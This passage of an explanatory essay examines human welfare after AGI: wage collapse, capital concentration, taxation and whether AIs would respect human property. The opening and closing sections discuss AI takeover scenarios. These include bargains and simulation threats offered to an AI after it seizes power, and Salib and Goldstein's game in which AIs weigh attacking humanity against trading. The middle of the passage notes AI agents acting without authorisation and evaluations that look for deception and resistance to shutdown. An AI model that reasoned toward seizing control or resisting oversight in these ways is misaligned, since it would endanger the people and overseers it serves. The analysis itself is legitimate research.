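Under his version of the bargain, he would give an AI ten planets for leaving people alone, minus a deduction for anyone killed during the takeover, and ten more for improving Earth in ways its inhabitants did not object to. He would still give two planets to an AI that left only a small human population alive and free, or that killed everyone and ran them as uploads. An AI that found it difficult to spare everyone might therefore settle for the two planets.

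Humans could ask for more if the AI had limited aims. An AI that wanted only to survive, or to finish one large but bounded task, would have little use for most of the universe. Matolcsi suggests that simulators could guarantee such an AI's survival if it handed power to a successor built to be loyal to humans and to protect the old AI. The simulators would give the AI a 50% chance of survival if it only left people alone, and at most 25% if it harmed them needlessly. On these terms, the AI might return almost everything. But Matolcsi admits that it might prefer to conquer the universe, simulate its own early life many times and reward all the copies.

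An AI that cared about humans could give them as much as it liked, so care does not have the same limit. How much it gave would depend on whether its concern could be satisfied. If it devoted a trillionth of the 4 billion galaxies to people, they would receive about 400 million stars, enough for almost any life they could want. If it wanted only that humans should continue to exist, it would have no reason to provide more than a single well-kept settlement.

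Neither kind of AI has much reason to share control. Even a generous AI would probably forbid people from building a rival, and Matolcsi's test requires it to. Humans might govern themselves in every other respect, but they would have no way to change the arrangement if they came to regret it.

### Evidence from present AI systems

Researchers can at least question and test existing AI systems. They can ask a language model to choose between, say, one stranger's life and a sum of money for charity, repeat this with thousands of pairs and calculate how the model ranks the options. Some developers also publish alignment assessments with new models. In these assessments, developers place a model in staged situations and look for deception, sabotage or resistance to being switched off.

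Good results would not settle the dispute over whether an AI would care slightly about humans. Christiano would expect a system trained on human writing and rewarded for kindness to keep some of that kindness. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time need not be "95 percent nice", because many reasons to act nicely in training would not carry over once it had the power to reshape the world. They also suspect that an AI that did pick up some real concern would lose it when it reflected on its values and modified itself.

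These methods also cannot detect values as small as the ones in dispute. One model might value human survival at a billionth of everything it wants, and another not at all. A few thousand questions would not distinguish them if developers had trained both to give the same considerate answers. Most such questions also involve trading one person's life against another's or against money, whereas a dominant AI would be trading human lives against its own aims.

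Bad results are just as hard to interpret. AI agents have sometimes taken actions their operators did not authorise, which suggests that developers do not fully control what their systems pursue. That is a reason to worry about a takeover, but it is much weaker evidence of what would happen to people afterwards, since an AI could disobey its developers and still care enough about humans to leave them a planet.

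## Could wages fall below what a person needs to live?

Humans could also end up with little even if every AI obeys its owner and nobody seizes anything. Most people work for a living, and their pay depends on who or what else can do the work. Economists who study this question usually assume *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), technology that can do every job a person can, including physical jobs and any new ones that appear. Matthew Barnett argues in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that AGI could push pay below the subsistence wage, the lowest wage that buys the food and other things a person needs to stay alive.

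### What one more worker adds

In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output. If a fifth barista brings a café an extra £90 a day after ingredients, the owner will pay up to £90 for her, and if the owner offers much less, a rival can profitably hire her away. A sixth barista sharing the same coffee machine adds less than the fifth, so wages fall when the number of workers grows and the equipment does not. An AI that can do the whole job has the same effect on wages as another barista, and the supply of AI hardware can grow much faster than the human population.

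Barnett writes the output of the whole economy as

Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ Wᶜ

where L is labour (people and AIs together), K is capital such as factories and machines, W is land and A is the level of technology. The exponents are positive and add up to 1, so doubling labour, capital and land together doubles output. But nobody can make more land, so W stays fixed. The wage w is the derivative of output with respect to labour:

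w = ∂Y/∂L = a A Lᵃ⁻¹ Kᵇ Wᶜ

Better technology and more capital raise the wage. More labour lowers it, because a − 1 is negative.

Suppose a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, and AI multiplies the workforce by 1,000. If nothing else changes, the wage falls to 1,000^(−0.4), or about 6%, of its original level. If capital also grows a thousandfold, the wage falls to 1,000^(−0.1), or about half, of its original level. Technology would then have to double to restore the original wage.

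| What grows | Output | Wage | Rent on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour × 1,000 | × 63 | × 0.06 | × 63 |
| Labour and capital × 1,000 | × 501 | × 0.5 | × 501 |
| Labour and capital × 1,000, technology × 2 | × 1,002 | × 1 | × 1,002 |

Barnett thinks something like the first row could happen soon after AGI arrives. The world's computing power doubles every few years, but doubling the American railway network would take a huge effort of planning and permitting. AIs would also build infrastructure and do research, though, so capital and technology would grow too. He finds it plausible that wages would stay steady or rise for many years.

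In the long run he expects the second row to prevail, because technology cannot improve forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, a growing number of AIs must share the same land and energy.

How far wages fall in this model depends heavily on the exponent for land. If it were 0.02 instead of 0.1, a thousandfold increase in labour and capital would lower wages by only about 13%. The formula also assumes that landowners' share of income stays constant. If land were hard to replace, their share would rise as everything else became plentiful, and wages would fall further.

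### From the cost of a person to the cost of an AI

For most of history, the average wage did not stay below what a worker needed to live. When the population outgrew the farmland and pay dropped below subsistence, people died of hunger, labour became scarcer and pay recovered.

With AI workers, wages could fall below what a person needs to live, because AIs would keep working as long as they earned enough to cover their electricity and hardware. The wage could then settle at the running cost of an AI that does the same work. Barnett expects this cost to be low. People get tired, lose concentration and forget things, so an AI without these weaknesses would produce more per unit of energy even if its hardware were no more efficient than a brain.

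Cheap AI would not necessarily make food cheap, even if AIs ran the farms, because food takes land and sunlight, and AIs would need both. In the table above, the wage divided by the rent on land falls to a thousandth in every row, including the one where technology doubles. Better technology raises wages and rents by the same factor, so it does not help a worker rent more land. It helps only if people can live on less land, for instance because crop yields rise.

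A rough calculation shows how AI could compete with people for land. A person needs about 100 watts of food energy. If crops turn 1% of the sunlight they receive into food, feeding that person takes a field that receives 10,000 watts of sunlight. Solar panels that convert 20% would produce 2,000 watts of electricity on the same field. Once 2,000 watts can run an AI that earns more than the person does, the AI's owner can outbid that person for the field.

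Barnett imagines AIs so numerous that land for growing food becomes scarce throughout the solar system, though he grants that this may seem very speculative. Land on Earth would stay affordable for longer if companies put their computers in deserts or in orbit, where they wouldn't displace crops.

### Comparative advantage

People often reply that humans will always have a *comparative advantage* in something. The nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo developed this idea to explain why two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything.

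Suppose that in an hour a worker in Northland can bake 10 loaves or sew 20 shirts, and a worker in Southland can bake one loaf or sew one shirt. Northland gives up two shirts for each loaf it bakes, while Southland gives up only one. If Southland bakes bread and trades each loaf for one and a half of Northland's shirts, both countries are better off, because Southland's workers get one and a half shirts for an hour's work instead of one, and Northland gives up one and a half shirts for a loaf instead of two.

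If Southland's workers were a thousand times less productive at both jobs, they would still give up one shirt for each loaf they made, so they would gain from trade by the same proportion as before. But an hour's work would buy only a thousandth of a loaf, and they would starve. Comparative advantage guarantees that trading is better than not trading but, as Barnett points out, it is compatible with any wage, however low.

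A defender of the principle could answer that AI makes Northland more productive without making Southland less so, and that Southlanders can always go back to baking their own bread. This is true as long as they keep their fields and ovens, but Yudkowsky disputes that they would. Europeans who reached the Americas may have profited more from taking the land of the people there than from trading with them, because the land may have been worth more than those people's labour. In a market, tenants can lose their land without anyone using force, because somebody else can pay a higher rent.

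### The horses

Yudkowsky also observes that Ricardo's law did not stop horses from being sent to glue factories once cars arrived. On American farms, horses were replaced mainly by tractors. The number of farm horses fell every year, from 21.4 million at the start of 1915 to 9.3 million at the start of 1944, according to *Show Less Horses*, a 1944 newspaper item.

Farms had about 246,000 tractors in 1920 and 4.69 million in 1954, when only 4.1 million horses and mules were left (Southeast AgNet 2026, drawing on the 1954 census of agriculture). The number of horses and mules had fallen by roughly two-thirds since 1944, much faster than at the start of the decline.

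A horse in 1954 could pull a plough as well as its grandparents had, and there was surely some task at which it compared least badly with a tractor. But farmers stopped keeping horses whose work was worth less than the cost of their feed. Similarly, a worker could still have some task at which she compared least badly with AI, yet earn too little to buy food.

The comparison is much weaker as a prediction of what would happen to people. Horses owned nothing and had no vote, and their owners decided how many to breed. People whose wages collapsed might still live on investments, public support or charity, which is why Barnett is broadly optimistic about human welfare despite his forecast for wages.

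### Wages could rise for a long time and then collapse

Barnett's model starts with AI that can already do everything. Korinek and Suh (2024) model the path to that point in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They divide all work into tiny tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold, which rises over time. People can do any task, and only people can do the tasks above the threshold. The tasks depend on one another, so a shortage of one limits how much the rest can produce.

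Automation has two opposite effects on pay here. It raises output by letting plentiful machines take over tasks from scarce workers, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. But it also leaves the same number of workers competing for fewer tasks, which pushes pay down. The first effect is stronger early on, so automation raises pay at first and lowers it later.

In one of their examples, there is ten times as much capital as labour, and the tasks are hard to substitute for one another. Their formulas give the following path for the wage and output, both set at 1 before any automation.

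| Share of tasks automated | Wage | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| 82% | 6.8 | 8.2 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 11.0 |
| 91% | 1.0 | 11.0 |

Workers do extremely well until machines can perform about four-fifths of all tasks. They then lose about 85% of their pay as automation advances by another nine percentage points. Output keeps rising throughout, and nearly all of it goes to the owners of capital.

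The threshold at which labour stops being scarce depends only on the ratio of capital to labour. If K is the amount of capital, L the amount of labour and Φ the automated share of tasks, each automated task receives K/Φ units of capital and each remaining human task receives L/(1 − Φ) units of labour. When these two amounts are equal, workers no longer benefit from being scarce, and some of them have to compete with machines on automated tasks. This happens at Φ = K/(K + L), which is 10/11 or about 91% in the example, where there is ten times as much capital as labour. More capital raises the threshold, so wages depend on how fast automation advances relative to investment.

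Korinek and Suh simulate several versions of this race. If about 1% of the remaining tasks become automatable each year and some always remain, output and wages both keep growing roughly as they did in rich countries over the past century. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise a little and then collapse before automation is complete, while output growth eventually reaches 18% a year. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In a fourth version, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse at first but begin to recover in about the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

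Adding a fixed input such as land or minerals changes the outcome of the gradual scenario. If that input earns 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after 25 years, even though some tasks can never be automated. This happens because investment runs into diminishing returns and falls behind automation.

A "collapse" in wages does not necessarily mean starvation. In the table, wages fall back to exactly what they were before any automation. That result follows from assuming, for simplicity and not from data, that a unit of labour and a unit of capital are equally productive at every automated task. The model can therefore show how suddenly wages could go from rising to falling, but not whether people could live on the final wage.

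### When wages would hold up

Fast technical progress is the most obvious way to keep wages above subsistence. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages recover and grow ever faster if machines automate research as well as production. Like Barnett, they think fixed inputs would eventually limit progress, but they have no model that combines the two. According to *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, a paper from October 2026, labour income close to full automation is proportional to the share of work that still needs humans, multiplied by a term for how productive their surroundings are. If that share halves while the productivity term triples, labour income rises by half.

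Even without further progress, full automation lowers wages only under certain conditions. Let R be the amount of robot labour and H the amount of human labour, and consider three simple economies:

- **Y = R + H.** Robots and people are interchangeable, and nothing else is scarce. One more person adds 1 unit of output whether there are a hundred robots or a million, so wages stay the same.
- **Y = √(R + H).** They are interchangeable, but they crowd each other. When the workforce grows a hundredfold, what one more person adds falls to a tenth.
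- **Y = (√R + √H)².** People are slightly different from robots, and there is no crowding. With one person and 100 robots the wage is 11, and with 10,000 robots it is 101.

In the third economy, labour's share of income drops from 9% to 1% while the wage rises ninefold, so a shrinking labour share does not by itself make workers poor. Barnett's conclusion depends on both close substitution and crowding. Crowding is probably weak at present, because only a small part of income goes to the owners of natural resources, but it would strengthen as AIs multiplied.

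Wages could also fall without any crowding if investors stopped buying equipment for people to use. A delivery driver earns a decent wage partly because somebody has bought a van for her to drive. If investors can earn more by putting the same money into a driverless fleet, she may have to deliver on foot, which would mean fewer deliveries and lower pay.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more hopeful about average pay. In his model, AI eventually does all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and food, but may leave people some work that it doesn't depend on, such as hospitality and live performance. In both kinds of work, a person can earn at most what it would cost to have computers do the job. Someone whose work saves £50 of computing a day can earn £50 a day, even if AI could do her job.

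Since computing power keeps growing and the human contribution does not, labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates of up to 10¹⁸ operations per second for one human brain and 10⁵⁴ for all the computers that might exist in the long run. Eight billion brains would supply less than 10²⁸.

Restrepo nevertheless proves that total wages would be higher than in a world without AGI. If a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone where nobody uses AGI, they could produce what such a group produced before AGI. In a competitive economy, no such move would increase total output, so the group must already be earning at least that much. The proof assumes that human work and computing are the only scarce inputs. If the people in the zone also need land, they have to outbid the AI economy for it, which puts them in the same position as the Southlanders who could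 not keep their fields. Restrepo accepts this limit but expects AGI to expand the supply of usable land and energy. He adds that wages and land rents together would still rise, which would help people who own land.

In *Discussion*, their published comment on his chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers would benefit. They point to scarce materials, space and energy, and object that his proof starts from an economy with no automation, whereas the real one is already partly automated. The starting point matters a great deal in Korinek and Suh's example, where workers are no worse off at 91% automation than at zero but have lost most of what they had at 82%.

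### Work that people want from people

Some customers may insist on human workers no matter what machines can do. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. If enough of these jobs remain, labour stays scarce and wages can keep growing after full automation becomes possible. Thompson and colleagues add professional sport, where spectators pay to see human struggle and achievement.

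Restrepo doubts that the preference for human workers is strong in most other work. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. Human judges might also lose their protected position if AI judges proved clearly fairer. Athletes are safer, but few people earn a living from sport today. How many people could earn a living from human-only services after AGI would depend on how much the owners of AI wanted to spend on those services.

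Physical work might last longer because tasks such as walking over rough ground and handling unfamiliar objects feel easy to people but take a great deal of computation. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that people could keep such jobs, and a positive share of income, for a long time if automating them takes enough computing power. They would keep them forever only if automation were impossible or computing power stopped growing. Cost can also delay automation. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of visual tasks that computers could already do, which estimated that employing people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

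Governments could also slow automation. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, a government that wanted wages to grow as fast as possible would let automation run freely for 14 years and then hold it back. Wages would keep growing instead of collapsing, but the country would eventually forgo almost all the output it could have produced.

### What the labour market shows in 2026

Recent evidence does not suggest that industrial economies have automated past the point where wages peak. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, wages are highest at one particular labour share, which depends only on the amount of capital per worker. Above that share, further automation raises wages even though workers receive a smaller part of output. Autor and Kausik estimate that the United States and all eleven other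 industrialised countries they examined are above it, so more automation should increase pay. By their calculation, the falling labour share accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019.

These estimates are weak evidence about full automation. They come from economies in which machines still need people for much of the work, and they assume there is none of the crowding on which Barnett's argument depends. In the relationship that Autor and Kausik describe, automation also lowers wages beyond a certain point, and knowing that an economy is short of that point today doesn't tell us how quickly AI could push it past. In Korinek and Suh's example, wages reach their highest level in history just before workers lose most of their pay.

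Employment figures are an even poorer guide. Overall pay can rise despite layoffs in one occupation, as long as the people who lose their jobs can move to tasks that machines cannot do. Employment can also stay high when wages are very low, because people who need money will take poorly paid work. A lasting fall in wages across both office and manual jobs, while output grew several times faster than usual, would be much stronger evidence that labour was becoming less scarce.

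## Would owning capital keep people well off?

If wages collapse, people will need another source of income. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) predicts that most people will still end up far richer than they are now, because dividends, rent and government payments could all grow enormously once machines do the work. Suppose for now that everyone, including any AI system, respects property rights. How well people live then depends on what they own, what others give them and what they need to buy.

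### Living on something other than wages

Barnett and colleagues compare future humans to the citizens of Qatar. Migrants make up about 94% of the country's workforce, but most welfare benefits go only to citizens, who can retire at 50 with a pension of at least $5,700 a month. After full automation, AI systems and robots would do the migrants' work, and all of humanity would live like the citizens.

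They also calculate that if US output grew tenfold, which they consider a very conservative guess, and tax revenue grew with it, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. For roughly 270 million adults, this would cost about $40 trillion a year, which is more than the American economy produces today but only about 13% of what an economy ten times as large would produce. Rich countries already spend 15% to 35% of their output on pensions, health care and other social programmes.

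The payment would therefore be affordable, but it would not buy ten times as much of everything. If land rents also rose tenfold, $150,000 would rent only as much land as $15,000 does now.

Barnett and colleagues expect even a small portfolio to pay for a comfortable retirement. They concede that people who own almost nothing before full automation could lead dreary lives or even starve, but they think this is unlikely for citizens of rich democracies, which have tended to redistribute more as they have grown richer. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion. In Qatar, which they use as a comparison, the migrants who do most of the work do not qualify for most of the benefits. Someone in a poor country with no AI companies to tax could be excluded in the same way.

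### Why owners could receive nearly all income

Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, agree that full automation would bring enormous growth. But unless governments redistribute wealth, they expect almost everything to eventually belong to the people who are richest when full automation arrives, or to their heirs. They build on the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that wealth keeps concentrating because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, but that wealth will probably concentrate this way in the future.

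They illustrate the past with a desert where a few people own all the oases. An owner who digs another oasis earns more. But if all the owners keep digging until the desert is a swamp, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls, and everyone who drinks it benefits. Machines have been like this water because extra machines add little without enough people to operate them. Accumulating capital has therefore lowered the return on it and raised wages. Economists call capital and labour *gross complements* in this case. They call them *gross substitutes* if extra capital stays useful enough that the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners, rises as capital accumulates.

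A standard formula shows how much this matters:

capital income ÷ labour income = c × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Here K/L is the amount of capital per worker, c is a constant and σ, the *elasticity of substitution*, measures how easily firms can replace workers with capital or capital with workers. Suppose capital owners start with a third of all income and capital per worker grows a hundredfold. If σ is 0.5, their share falls to about 0.5%. If σ is 2, it rises to 83%, and another hundredfold increase takes it to 98%.

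Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been highly substitutable for labour in the United States. They expect this to change once robots can do whatever a worker does. Even without new technology, capital's share of income could rise because, as *Growth Automation and the Log Run Share* (2021) points out, an investor can buy any number of identical machines but cannot buy workers in the same way.

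In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht agrees that the capital share could rise a great deal but doubts that it would reach 100%. He argues that this would require either people to become perfectly replaceable in every task or capital to accumulate without limit. Capital can accumulate without limit only if each new machine earns more than savers demand, however many machines already exist. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value every year because better models keep appearing, and savers want another 3% for waiting, the return has to stay above 33% forever. If it falls below that, accumulation stops, and the capital share might settle at 70% or 80%.

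Whether capital's share of income stops at 70% or reaches 100% matters most to people who own nothing. If labour's share fell from 60% to 30% while output grew tenfold, total wages would still be five times as high. But under Albrecht's argument, workers have limited protection in the long run. Hardware would become obsolete more slowly once technology matured, which would lower the return that savers demand. If shortages of land and energy stopped accumulation instead, much of the income would go to the owners of those resources. Trammell and Patel expect nearly all income to go to owners of natural resources eventually, though perhaps not for a long time.

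### Who owns the machines now

About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If everyone held the same mix of assets, income inequality would rise to about 0.75 as the share of income going to owners of capital approached 100%.

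People with little wealth own few of the assets likely to gain most from AI. As of 2022, 42% of Americans held no shares. The richest 1% own 54% of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the poorer half own 1%. Ownership of AI start-ups, which might grow fastest of all, is even more concentrated.

About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in real estate, mostly their own homes. Trammell and Patel consider a cheap house almost uniquely unsuited to benefiting from automation, because it plays no part in making computers, robots or energy. Land could become much more valuable, but a typical house comes with little of it. The price of the median American house, about $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of a house's value comes from the building or from being near other people, and both would matter less. But even if a house gains little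 from automation, owning it protects a family against rising rents, which could matter more than a rising share price to someone with no wage.

Trammell and Patel think income inequality would level off at a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95 if everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no losses, saved the same fraction of income and earned the same return. The highest ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They expect inequality to keep growing past 0.95, because the rich tend to save more and can invest in private companies closed to small savers. Private companies held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now.

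Today, people can recover from a bad start by working. After full automation, a young person without an inheritance would have no wage to save from, and a family that spent its capital could almost never earn it back. Some people could lose out even while the economy grew. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models a growing economy in which automation raises total consumption but leaves low-skilled households with few assets consuming less than they would without it.

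Poor countries would have a similar problem. For about 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich ones, largely because imported equipment and know-how make their workers much more productive. They would lose that advantage if robots could work anywhere, and each country's income per person would depend roughly on how much capital it started with. Countries rich in oil or minerals might still catch up a little. But natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income, and foreigners own many of the developing world's resources, including about half of South Africa's.

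### A small share of a much larger economy

Dilution can shrink people's share of wealth without making them poorer in absolute terms. Suppose most people together hold 90 units of wealth, which grow at 5% a year, and a small minority holds 10 units, which grow at 10%. After *t* years, the majority's share is

90 × 1.05ᵗ ÷ (90 × 1.05ᵗ + 10 × 1.10ᵗ)

The last column below shows how much land the majority could buy if land prices rose in step with total wealth.

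| Years | Majority's wealth | Total wealth | Majority's share | Land the majority could buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 1 | × 1 | 90% | 100% |
| 50 | × 11 | × 22 | 47% | 52% |
| 100 | × 130 | × 1,500 | 8% | 9% |
| 150 | × 1,500 | × 163,000 | 0.8% | 0.9% |

After a century, the majority can buy about 130 times as many manufactured goods, if the prices of those goods have not changed, but only 9% as much land. This happens even if land prices rise only as fast as the economy. In Barnett's model of wages, too, rents rise exactly as fast as output.

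Whether the majority is poor therefore depends on how much land it takes to meet its needs. A family might start with enough wealth to buy twenty times the land needed to feed it. After 100 years its wealth would buy only 1.8 times the land needed, and after about 113 years it would not buy enough. Doubling crop yields would delay this by only about 15 years. The family could own many machines that no billionaire can buy today and still be unable to afford enough food.

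A family that already owned a farm would be safe, because dilution harms only people who have to buy or rent. Land would also be a good investment in this example, since by the end of the century its price would be rising at nearly 10% a year. Families that traded some of their other assets for land early on would fall behind much less. Only people with something to trade can use this hedge, though, and it works less well once other buyers bid up the price.

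The majority's wealth might grow more slowly than the minority's simply because the majority spends more. If everyone earned a 10% annual return, and the majority spent half of it while the minority reinvested everything, the majority's wealth would grow at 5% a year. A majority family that started with $100,000 would spend $5,000 in the first year and about $660,000 a year a century later. If land stayed affordable, few people would call that poverty, even though the majority's share of wealth had fallen to 8%.

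The fast-growing minority might not be human. In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that they take human ownership of capital for granted. If AI systems could own property, the wealth of those that aimed for the highest returns would outgrow that of every human investor. A reader of Trammell and Patel's essay similarly argued that rapid change would create new kinds of capital faster than people could buy into them, and that the human share would fall to roughly zero. Humanity could lose nearly all its share this way even if everyone obeyed property law.

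### Does it matter if others own everything?

In *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter Stratechery argues that AI able to do every job could provide everyone with food, clothing and any service they can imagine. He asks why anyone would need to own the robots if every material desire were already met. (He also doubts that humans would still control such an AI under today's property laws.) But even if robots could provide for everyone, they might provide only for those who pay. If goods cost almost nothing to make, a little charity would supply plenty of them to people who can't pay. Providing those people with land would be much harder.

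Thompson also expects people to keep wanting things made or done by other people, which would pass some of the owners' money on to everyone else. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, described an experiment with real payments. People offered much more for a one-off art print if a person had made it than if an AI had. When there were 500 copies, they offered much less for the human-made print but no less for the AI-made one.

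Trammell predicted in the same interview that spending on work valued because a human did it would stay a negligible share of all spending, though he said it could go either way. He compared it to the share spent on singers, which has stayed tiny since medieval Mongolia because people kept inventing other things to buy. But if the economy grew to a hundred times its current size, 1% of it would equal everything the world produces today, so even a negligible share could support many people if land remained cheap.

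Mowshowitz cares more about absolute living standards than about shares of total wealth. He would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. He thinks Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises but finds the premises implausible. But he doesn't think markets alone would be enough to support everyone, because people whose work is worth nothing will die without capital or help, however cheap goods become. He thinks a very small tax would keep everyone in great comfort, provided humans stayed in control and could collect it.

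The dilution example supports him. After 100 years, a tax of 0.1% of total wealth would raise about 150 units, one and a half times what everyone owned at the start. But if land prices had risen as fast as total wealth, that money would buy only as much land as 0.1% of total wealth did at the start. A payment set as a percentage of the economy would at least keep up with rents, while a fixed sum that looked generous at first could eventually leave people hungry.

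### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel think a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated worldwide, is essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. A single country would struggle to impose one, because robot factories need no local workforce and could move almost anywhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and responds to a tax rise in one by putting all new investment in the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after around a decade if the return is 5% a year, but within a year if it is 100%. A successful tax haven might soon outgrow the rest of the world combined and no longer fear sanctions.

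Albrecht argues that even a perfectly coordinated tax could hurt workers. If savers require a 5% return after tax, a 50% tax on capital income means an investment has to earn 10% before tax. Investors then stop paying for equipment that would earn between 5% and 10%, and workers with less equipment produce and earn less. The easier it is for firms to replace people with machines, the more investment the tax deters.

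This is a strong reason not to rush into heavy capital taxes while most people still live on wages. Mowshowitz thinks redistribution would be easy in a fully automated economy, but he calls wealth taxes today destructive. Once wages are close to zero, the objection is much weaker. A tax could still slow growth and eventually reduce what the government could hand out, but someone with no wage and no assets would be better off with a share of a slower-growing economy than with nothing.

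How much growth people would give up depends on the tax. In *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, a tax high enough to eliminate automation protects the wages of exposed workers but lowers total consumption by about 15% and the capital stock by 39%. In a later addition to their essay, Trammell and Patel note that a flat consumption tax, paid back to everyone in equal amounts, would not discourage saving in a simple economy driven by capital. It would not stop wealth from concentrating, but that may not matter much if the aim is to keep people fed and housed.

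They are less enthusiastic about taxing land and other natural resources. Such a tax doesn't reduce the supply of land or drive it abroad, but it can never raise more than the rent, which they put at about 5% of income. That is too little to cap inequality, but the tax is well suited to preventing the kind of poverty that dilution could cause. If a government collected all land rent and divided it equally, each person could afford to rent an equal share of the land by value, however high rents rose. In an American economy ten times its present size, 5% of income would be about $55,000 per adult. Existing landowners would have good reason to resist, because they would lose nearly all the resale value of their land.

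Trammell and Patel particularly favour taxing large inheritances. People seem to care less about what they leave to heirs than about what they spend themselves, so this tax should reduce saving less than other taxes would. Mowshowitz replies that the very rich might stop dying, and so leave no inheritances to tax.

The owners of capital might not allow any of these taxes. *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) models a state that represents these owners and fears a workers' revolt. The state can limit automation, redistribute income or repress political action.

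### Sharing ownership

Governments could also give people capital instead of taxing the income from it. Trammell and Patel argue that only this would spread control of production as well as income. They suggest subsidising small inheritances, possibly with a payment to every newborn, and helping small savers pool their money so they earn the same returns as large investors. They also consider making it easier for fast-growing firms to sell shares to the public.

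Giving everyone a stake once would not be enough if people could sell it. Some would spend the money or lose it in bad investments, and they would have no wages to rebuild their savings. Trammell and Patel raise the possibility of limiting how quickly people may spend their assets. Alternatively, a public fund could own shares on everyone's behalf and pay out part of the income. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) models a basic income paid from AI profits and finds that if the public received a larger share of those profits, a government could afford the payments with less capable AI. The payments would also be easier to fund if a few firms controlled most advanced AI, because competition would reduce profits.

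A fund's share could be diluted too. Suppose it starts with 10% of all capital, everyone earns 10% a year, and the other owners reinvest everything. If the fund pays out half its income, its share falls to about 0.1% after a century, although its payments have grown 130-fold. If it reinvests everything, it keeps its share but pays out nothing. A fund meant to provide both an income and lasting influence would need new assets regularly, for instance a small percentage of every large company's shares each year.

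A national fund would do little for people in other countries. The people most likely to need help would be in countries with little capital to share, where robots had ended the advantage of cheap labour. They would depend on transfers from the countries that own the machines, a hope that Trammell and Patel call even more utopian than a global capital tax.

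## Would AI systems seize human property or respect it?

People without wages can live on shares, land and government payments only as long as nobody takes these away. Once AI systems do most of the work, they will probably also run the banks, the police and the armed forces, so they could take what humans own. Even AIs that cared nothing for people might leave human property alone if they would lose more than they gained by taking it.

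### What trade is worth

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law review article, Salib and Goldstein ask whether the loss of trade would give AI systems a reason not to seize human property. They consider systems of roughly human ability whose goals conflict with ours. Under present law, such a system belongs to its developer, who can delete or retrain it at will. The developer will want to, because an AI that pursues its own goals is worth less than one that doesn't. The AI therefore has reason to attack first, and people who expect this have reason to attack before it does.

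Salib and Goldstein describe this as a game in which each side either attacks, meaning it tries to disempower the other for good, or leaves the other alone.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000, humans 3,000 |

Whatever humans do, the AIs do better by attacking. They get 1,000 instead of 0 if humans attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if humans don't. Humans are in the same position, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have gotten 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Only the order of the numbers matters.

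A treaty would not help, because if one side broke it by destroying the other, no court would be left to hear the case. Courts can enforce small bargains, such as an hour of computing time in exchange for help with a vaccine, so Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations already can. If each bargain is worth 3 to each side, a single bargain is worth far less than the 5,000 gained from an attack. But an attack ends all future bargains, and 1,667 of them are worth 5,001.

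| | Humans attack | Humans keep trading |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs keep trading** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Peace is now the best outcome for both sides, but it still depends on trust. A side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. If V is the total value of trade and *p* is the probability that the other side keeps trading, then trading brings *p*V on average and attacking brings 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*). Trading is better only if

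*p* > 1,000 ÷ (V − 4,000)

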